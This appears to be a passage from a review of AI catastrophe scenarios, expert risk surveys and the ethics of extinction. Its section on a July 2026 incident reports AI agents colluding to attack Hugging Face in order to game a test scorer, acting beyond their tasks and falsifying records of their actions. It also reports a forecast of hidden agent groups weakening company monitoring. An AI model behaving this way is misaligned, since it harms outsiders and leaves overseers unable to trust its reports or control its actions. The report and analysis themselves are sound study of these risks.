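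Martin's war stories are less definite about extinction. In the 60 Second War, Earth becomes only "potentially" uninhabitable, so the death toll could be anywhere from a few billion people to everyone. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the most hopeful in the table, but it leaves a few people with the kind of power that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

Martin also scores some scenarios from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity, where a severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe. The conquest in 2084 gets 2 for plausibility and 6 for severity. Its plausibility is low partly because China would need an enormous military lead, perhaps equivalent to a century of progress, to attack nuclear-armed countries with confidence. Silent Strings, in which a coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology mainly through propaganda and economic pressure, gets 3 and 5. Martin considers war the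 greatest threat overall, because its severity is high and its plausibility moderate. Martin says the scores are based on intuition, and a 3 doesn't mean a 30% chance.

A detailed story is poor evidence of probability because every added detail makes the story less likely. The 60 Second War requires an arms race, new weapons on both sides, an invasion of Taiwan, the use of almost everything in both arsenals, and lasting damage to the biosphere. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before, the whole story would have about a 3% chance. Martin accepts that most of the war stories are "highly conjunctive", meaning that many things must all happen for them to come true.

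Readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario included the break in relations and added an invasion. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

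AI-driven war isn't necessarily unlikely just because each scenario is. If thirty mutually exclusive scenarios each had a 1% chance, the chance that one of them would happen would be 30%. But, as with the taxonomies, the number of scenarios people have written is no guide to the total probability. Scenarios are more useful for showing which steps a disaster would need, so that people can look for ways to block one. Catalytic Conflict, for example, would end early if NATO and Russia had a reliable way to tell each other about false alarms.

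### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

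Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They weren't trying to harm people or seize power, but they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and carried it out anyway. The incident is therefore a real example of AI systems harming an outsider as a means to an unrelated goal.

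The most important finding for the study of conflict is how well the agents worked together. They divided large projects among themselves, and one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest. Together, they achieved results that none could have achieved alone. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined.

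Models of war between humans and AI usually treat "the AI" as a single player. The attack makes this assumption more plausible, because hundreds of separate agents acted together although nobody had designed them to. Goldstein proposes making it harder for AI systems to coordinate, and the attack suggests that this would take more than running them separately. But cooperation was easy for these agents, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them and one agent's success did not hurt the others. Systems competing for land or energy might behave differently. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those that OpenAI had started, and many of the 1,200 had an unusual reason to cheat.

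No deaths from the attack have been reported. Even a million similar attacks would not reach the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe if none of them killed anyone. Judged by economic damage, the attack would fall in Stix and colleagues' mildest category, Deviation, unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. Some of the counts are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the records, and missed a small part of the agents' activity, but these limitations don't cast doubt on the main events.

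Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, still thinks the attack was a major warning. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares it with incidents six months earlier, in which single agents had cheated on their own tests, and says it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. If the company handed more and more of its work to these agents and models, the group might come to control how future AI was built. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too.

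The "50%" is a personal impression, because there is no scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One reader thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were just trying very hard to complete a task, though an AI that tries too hard to complete a task is what Bostrom and Soares fear. The stronger objection came from a reader who listed ways an AI could defeat humanity, such as a sudden robot coup or an engineered disease, and doubted that most of them would be available in six months. Of the four things RAND's team thought an AI would need to cause extinction, the agents showed only some ability to hide what they were doing. They had no aim of killing anyone, controlled no weapons or factories, and ran on computers that people could switch off.

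## Expert surveys and forecasts of each outcome

Researchers can't calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so they ask people to estimate it. The median estimate ranges from about one in a thousand to about one in two, depending on the group surveyed. The estimates differ partly because the groups disagree about AI and partly because they were asked about different outcomes.

### Forecasts of mass death

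The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. LEAP also surveys the public and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

In May and June 2026, the LEAP survey asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (at least 830 million people at today's population) within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median answers for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans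 at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

Rapid progress therefore multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve before 2030. To get an overall figure, a forecaster must also estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the scenarios equally likely, and ignored any in between, would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6%.

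LEAP's threshold is a number of deaths, so the 10% covers both human extinction and a war that kills 900 million people, and it doesn't show how the probability divides between them. It leaves out a takeover in which AI systems kill 5% of humanity and enslave everyone else forever.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Others considered dangers such as nuclear war substantial even without AI. Part of this disagreement may be about classification, since a nuclear war that began with an error in AI warning software could count as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

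Most of the experts expect AI to cause a much smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters have usually been much less worried than AI experts about extinction. The public gave 35%.

LEAP also asked experts about democratic decline, which is relevant to the danger of a few people using AI to rule. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will. Without an assumption about AI progress, the median forecast stays at about two. Authoritarian countries do not necessarily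 enslave people, and they can later become democracies, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

A different group of experts seems far more alarmed. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone.

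The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

LEAP's experts put the chance of an event with only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. The risks aren't independent, and a single disaster could count under several of them, which would explain some of the gap between the two sets of forecasts. The vague category of intangible harm may explain more. The forecasts are still hard to reconcile completely, though the headline about millions of deaths makes them look further apart than they are.

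### A survey of people who work on existential risk

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover pandemics and wars in which AI plays no part.

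Respondents' comments show that they understood the question differently. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. A third thought extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

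The organisers also asked where people working on these risks should put more resources. Preventing humans from seizing power with AI was the most popular choice, with 43 of the 59 respondents in favour of putting more into it. Respondents, on average, slightly favoured putting less into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. These answers don't imply that respondents thought a human dictator more likely than an AI takeover, since a smaller danger can merit more additional resources if hardly anyone is working on it.

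These answers are weak evidence of expert opinion in general, because people who thought the risks were small would have had little reason to attend. One critic added that the organisers had invited guests partly for their shared outlook, and that widely read memos at the event had promoted the risk of AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

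*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that asked the event's audience a question about existential risk from AI, adapted from a large survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The Harvard version also added the word "unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the gap may not be due only to who was asked.

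### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected separate forecasts of extinction and mass death, so it is the most useful of these projects for comparing them. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on various dangers, debated in teams and revised their forecasts between June and October 2022. They finished a month before ChatGPT was released, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

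The tournament used the usual thresholds, counting the death of 10% of humanity as a catastrophe and a fall to 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction caused by AI, they gave 0.38% and 3%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the totals for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for the experts as a whole.

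Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expected an AI catastrophe to kill everyone:

- superforecasters: 0.38 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 18%
- AI experts: 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave similar answers to this narrower question. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

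Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought them only about a tenth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Their forecasts imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in a hundred would end in extinction, compared with nearly one AI catastrophe in five. This fits RAND's physical argument that nuclear weapons would leave survivors, and the worry that an AI could keep looking for them.

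These ratios are somewhat uncertain. Different forecasters may have given the median answers on extinction and catastrophe, so the ratio of the two medians may not be any one person's view. The ratio also depends on the date. For 2050 it is about 22% for the AI experts but only 4% for the superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so their 3% is imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%.

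If the ratios for 2100 still held in 2026, LEAP's 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress would include about a 2% chance of extinction. This is a rough guess, because a much more capable AI might be both more likely to try to kill everyone and better at doing it.

### A debate between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why views differed so much. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were very concerned. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned expert for 31.

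The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

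The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The concerned experts' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many of the sceptics therefore expected humans to lose their leading role eventually, but they thought that it would happen slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond to the dangers. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

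Evidence from the next few years may do little to resolve the disagreement between the two groups. One of the strongest questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while the concerned group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding, so the same evidence might not persuade both.

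### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, and its results appeared in a journal two years later. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. To test the effect of wording, they asked each participant one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

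In the first question, the cause was "future AI advances" and there was no deadline. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In the second, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. The third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years, and the median was also 5%.

These answers are not quite consistent. If AI that nobody can control wipes out humanity, then advances in AI have caused human extinction, so the second outcome can't be more probable than the first. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumped from one to the other when that share passed half. Chance could explain a difference this small, but naming a cause may also have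 made the disaster easier to imagine, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the invasion of Poland.

Every participant was also asked to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category should include everything in the first extinction question and more, yet its mean was lower. Weighing the worst outcome against four others may have lowered the highest estimates.

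### What each question asked

The table gives median answers. Only one row is for extinction alone.

| Survey and respondents | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026, experts | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
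| LEAP, 2026, experts | At least four of the ten largest economies authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | About 25% |
| Summit, 2026, 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| Study of 24 risks, 2025, 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Within five years | Over 10% for 18 risks |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
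| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, with fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Debate, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned experts 20% |
| Debate, 2023 | Extinction, major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI | 1,000 years | Sceptics 30%, concerned experts 40% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No deadline | 5% |
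| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | No deadline | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from AI advances | 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | No deadline | 5% |

No row covers enslavement. The closest is the question about very low well-being, which would presumably include most forms of forced labour. It would also include a miserable world without slavery, and it would miss people whose rulers had conditioned them to say they were happy.

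### Why nobody can split the combined answers

The researchers' 5% covers both extinction and disempowerment, and the data don't show how it divides between them. A respondent who gave 4.9% to extinction and 0.1% to disempowerment would report the same number as one who gave the reverse.

The ratio from the 2022 tournament can't fill the gap because it compares extinction with deaths on a huge scale, and many forms of disempowerment involve few deaths or none. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after an AI takeover is a more suitable comparison, but it is one person's estimate, and disempowerment can also happen without a takeover.

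A later survey could ask a new group about each outcome separately, but adding its medians wouldn't reproduce the earlier result. Suppose three people treat the two outcomes as mutually exclusive and answer as follows.

| Person | Extinction | Disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The separate medians add up to 4%, but the median for either outcome is 10%. Means do add up, so publishing the mean for each outcome would avoid this problem. A survey would still need to define disempowerment, because two people at the summit with identical expectations could have given very different answers if only one of them regarded rule by benevolent AI successors as a loss.

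People also often repeat combined figures as if they covered only one outcome. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that AI researchers in the 2023 survey estimated a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, but the survey question also included disempowerment. The paper then lists individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

### How wording changes the numbers

Even for a single outcome, estimates can vary greatly with how the question is asked. In a test that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked members of the public about the risk from AI in two formats. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite this gap as an extreme example of how wording can affect answers. People who answer in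 whole percentages may use 5% to mean "unlikely" rather than a particular frequency.

Question framing probably affects experts less, but it still affects them. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecast for an even chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. For the question about tasks, the forecast for an even chance was also 34 years away when researchers gave a probability for a fixed year, but 17 years away when they gave a year for a fixed probability.

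Previous estimates may also have influenced the tournament's forecasters. Their briefing on AI listed seven such estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. A forecaster with no strong view might well have stayed near that number, although the superforecasters ended up far below it.

LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world had followed the rapid scenario, and at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to say it had been rapid. Multiplying the catastrophe forecasts by 23% therefore doesn't give the overall risk.

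### The forecasters' record

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that participants underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. But the median superforecaster overestimated progress in carbon capture, expecting machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the real figure was 0.01 million.

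More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in 2025, had himself expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

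Forecasts of 2025 benchmark results did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts were fairly close, with one large underestimate. People who expected very advanced AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was slower than in their *AI 2027* scenario, at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this figure to about 75%.

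The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to think their 2022 estimates of risk were too low by their own standards. When the tournament asked them to suppose that AGI or something equally transformative arrived by 2070, they raised their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 more than fourfold, to 1%. LEAP's experts make a similar adjustment for rapid progress. Forecasters who accept these conditional estimates should become more worried when they learn that AI is progressing faster than they expected.

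The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risk and found no significant correlation, so the results don't show that the most worried forecasters are right. Forecasters also can't tell from scores on mathematics tests whether an AI would want to kill people, whether it could reach remote islands, or how governments would react to a first disaster.

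On these questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and on average neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, which is a reason to prefer group medians to a famous individual's p(doom). But taking the median only reduces errors that differ from person to person, not errors that most of the group shares, such as the expectation that AI would improve slowly.

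### Whether long-range probabilities mean anything

Critics doubt that the researcher survey's numbers deserve the attention they get. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to the effective altruism movement and reports the view that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to that movement, helped fund both the survey and the 2023 debate. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so people already worried about AI could in principle have dominated the results.

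To keep activists from skewing their survey, Grace and colleagues described the subject vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 to everyone who took part. Their checks found no sign of a large bias. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. These are good answers to the charge that activists filled in the survey, but the 10% figure also means that most respondents were giving a quick opinion on something they hadn't studied closely. Grace and colleagues themselves warn against treating such predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

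The objection to long-range probabilities themselves is more serious. A weather forecaster who gives a 3% chance of rain on a thousand days should see rain on about thirty of them. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. The opposite result would teach the survivors very little. Suppose someone in 2026 gives equal credence to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and humanity is still here in 2100. Their credence in the superforecasters should then be

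0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

Three quarters of a century of survival would therefore change their confidence in either forecast by less than one percentage point. Even if the two forecasts were the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, survival would raise their confidence in the sceptics' forecast only from 50% to about 56%.

The tournament's organisers tried to reward good long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome by paying bonuses to people who accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. This encourages careful thought if the other participants are well informed, and there is some evidence that people who are good at it are also good at short-range forecasting. But it rewards agreement with other participants, who may all be wrong. Some participants were also not very careful. One participant recalled another who estimated that fewer than 100 people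 were yet to be born.

A probability that nobody can check may still describe a person's beliefs, and those beliefs have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 3% to extinction and 2% to a category of catastrophe that includes extinction has made a mistake, regardless of what happens. Comparisons within one set of answers are therefore probably more informative than the answers themselves. For example, LEAP's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress might hold even if all of its experts gave percentages that were too high.

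Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test. If an AI-driven event kills 50 people before 2050, someone who had trusted LEAP's experts and the public equally should then favour the experts by about 64% to 36%. Several such questions, at rising levels of severity, could produce a track record within a few decades. That record would cover only events far less severe than extinction, and the tournament's results so far do not show that people who predict small disasters well can also predict whether anyone would survive a very large one.

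## How much worse extinction is than the alternatives

How much worse extinction is than a lesser catastrophe depends on which losses count, and better forecasts of how likely each outcome is can't settle that. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to human extinction and a 10% chance to a war that kills half of humanity. If only deaths count, the war is the greater danger, with about 415 million expected deaths against 83 million from extinction. If the loss of everyone who would have lived later also counts, extinction could be the greater danger even though it is ten times less likely.

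### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He himself believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

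At today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the second would kill 83 million more than that. Parfit cared more about the second difference because of what could come afterwards. Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The survivors of the first war and their descendants could still have nearly all of that history.

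The scientists Carl Sagan and Richard Turco estimate this loss in a passage quoted in *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction*. If humanity lasts another 10 million years, with population and lifespan much as they are now, about a quadrillion people (10¹⁵) will have lived. Parfit's first war kills 8.2 billion people, so the second difference is about 120,000 times as large as the first. Even someone who gave each missing life a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a death would agree with Parfit.

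Parfit thought two groups would accept this conclusion for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret that the greatest achievements never came.

The size of the second difference depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about five more centuries, or about 50 billion births at the rate Sagan and Turco assume. The second difference would then be at most about six times the first. So if AI remained very dangerous forever, extinction would prevent fewer births than it would if the danger passed.

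Parfit's argument also assumes that the survivors would eventually replace the people who died. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics but question this assumption. If a war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories and other capital, each survivor would have about as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same, and in standard economic models couples would then have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population would permanently be half what it would otherwise have been. By the same reasoning, a war that destroyed 99% of people and capital would also remove 99% of future people, so Parfit's first difference (between peace and this war) would be 99 times his second (between this war and extinction).

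In the Malthusian model, by contrast, natural resources limit the population. Each survivor has more land and other resources, so families grow larger until the population reaches its old ceiling. Most economists think this model describes modern societies poorly, since fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. It may be a better guide over millions of years, because groups that have more children tend to make up a growing share of the population. Parfit's second group wouldn't need the population to recover fully, since 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany, could still produce a great deal of art and science.

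### Whether people who never exist lose anything

A more basic objection is that nobody suffers the loss Parfit describes. On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and nothing can be bad for people who are never born. On these views, the 99% war would be almost as bad as extinction, because it would kill almost as many people.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan notes in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) that most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life at all. He argues that if a child's future misery is a reason against creating it, its future happiness should be a reason in favour.

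In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) rejects a later version of this argument but accepts much of what McMahan says, including that possible people matter for their own sakes and that a good life would benefit them. Roberts argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome at some time. The miserable child's loss counts because the child exists and suffers, while the happy child who is never born suffers a loss only in a world that never contains that child, so the loss doesn't count. On this view, parents don't have to have children, but if they do, they should make things better for those children.

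Roberts and McMahan disagree most clearly about an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill would make everyone now alive as happy as possible but infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a well-being of 10 if they all take the pill. If many refuse, existing people have a well-being of 8, and many later people live at 10. McMahan thinks things would be worse if everyone took the pill, because of the people who would never exist. Roberts sees no need to explain that intuition, and holds that, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

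The condition "other things being equal" excludes any war. Even on Roberts's position, preventing extinction by violence matters, because killing 8.3 billion people would be a terrible harm to each of them. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing such disasters doesn't depend on the far future. McMahan points out that extinction can also harm the living in another way, since many people work on projects they expect later generations to continue, and would find their lives poorer if they knew they were the last. That harm would be large in a world that had slowly become infertile, but negligible in a war that killed everyone within hours.

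Some philosophers hold a view between these two, that extra lives add value but each adds less than the one before. Beckstead (2013) treats this and person-affecting views as two of the strongest objections to giving the far future overwhelming weight and argues against both.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and left out nuclear war. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

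Of the 257 British participants who saw this plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those (23%) thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater. Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

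The table gives the share who thought the second difference greater, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
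| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. Reminding people of the long run roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, which supports this conclusion. The sterility result is less secure because the difference from the plain version wasn't statistically significant in the American sample. The zebra result is ambiguous because people may feel less for individual zebras, as the researchers suppose, but they may also be used to valuing wild animals as species.

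The same team ran the American and student replications, and no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. The closest follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), used different questions. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within about a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons people rated most highly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. People do seem to care about the long run when a list of reasons reminds them of it.

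People don't weigh extinction in proportion to the number of deaths. In one of Coleman and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among those who had first considered the death of a city of a million people. If a 10% chance of losing that city were enough to make preventing it the top priority, then, judged by expected deaths, a chance of about 0.001% of losing everyone would be enough too. Considering the city first did not change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other current problems.

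These answers describe how people judge, which is not enough for an ethical argument. Half of the British participants still considered the first difference greater after the reminder. They may have reasoned badly, hold something like Roberts's view, or expect the future to be disappointing. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. The correlation with believing that an extra happy person improves the world was only 0.22. Two people with the same ethics could therefore answer differently because they disagree about how good the future will be.

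The 86% figure among people devoted to reducing existential risk doesn't show that reflection leads to Parfit's view either, since people who already held that view had more reason to choose that cause. Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit, which is suggestive, but careful thinkers can share a mistake. None of these experiments asked people to compare extinction with enslavement.

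### Extinction or permanent enslavement

The closest precedent for that comparison is the Cold War argument over whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan argued that a large nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination of the world, because most people under Soviet rule seemed to find their lives worth living. Anyone who preferred death to submission could still choose it under domination, but people killed in a war would have no choice. McMahan also argued that domination would allow future generations to exist, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever", and the Soviet Union did break up five years later.

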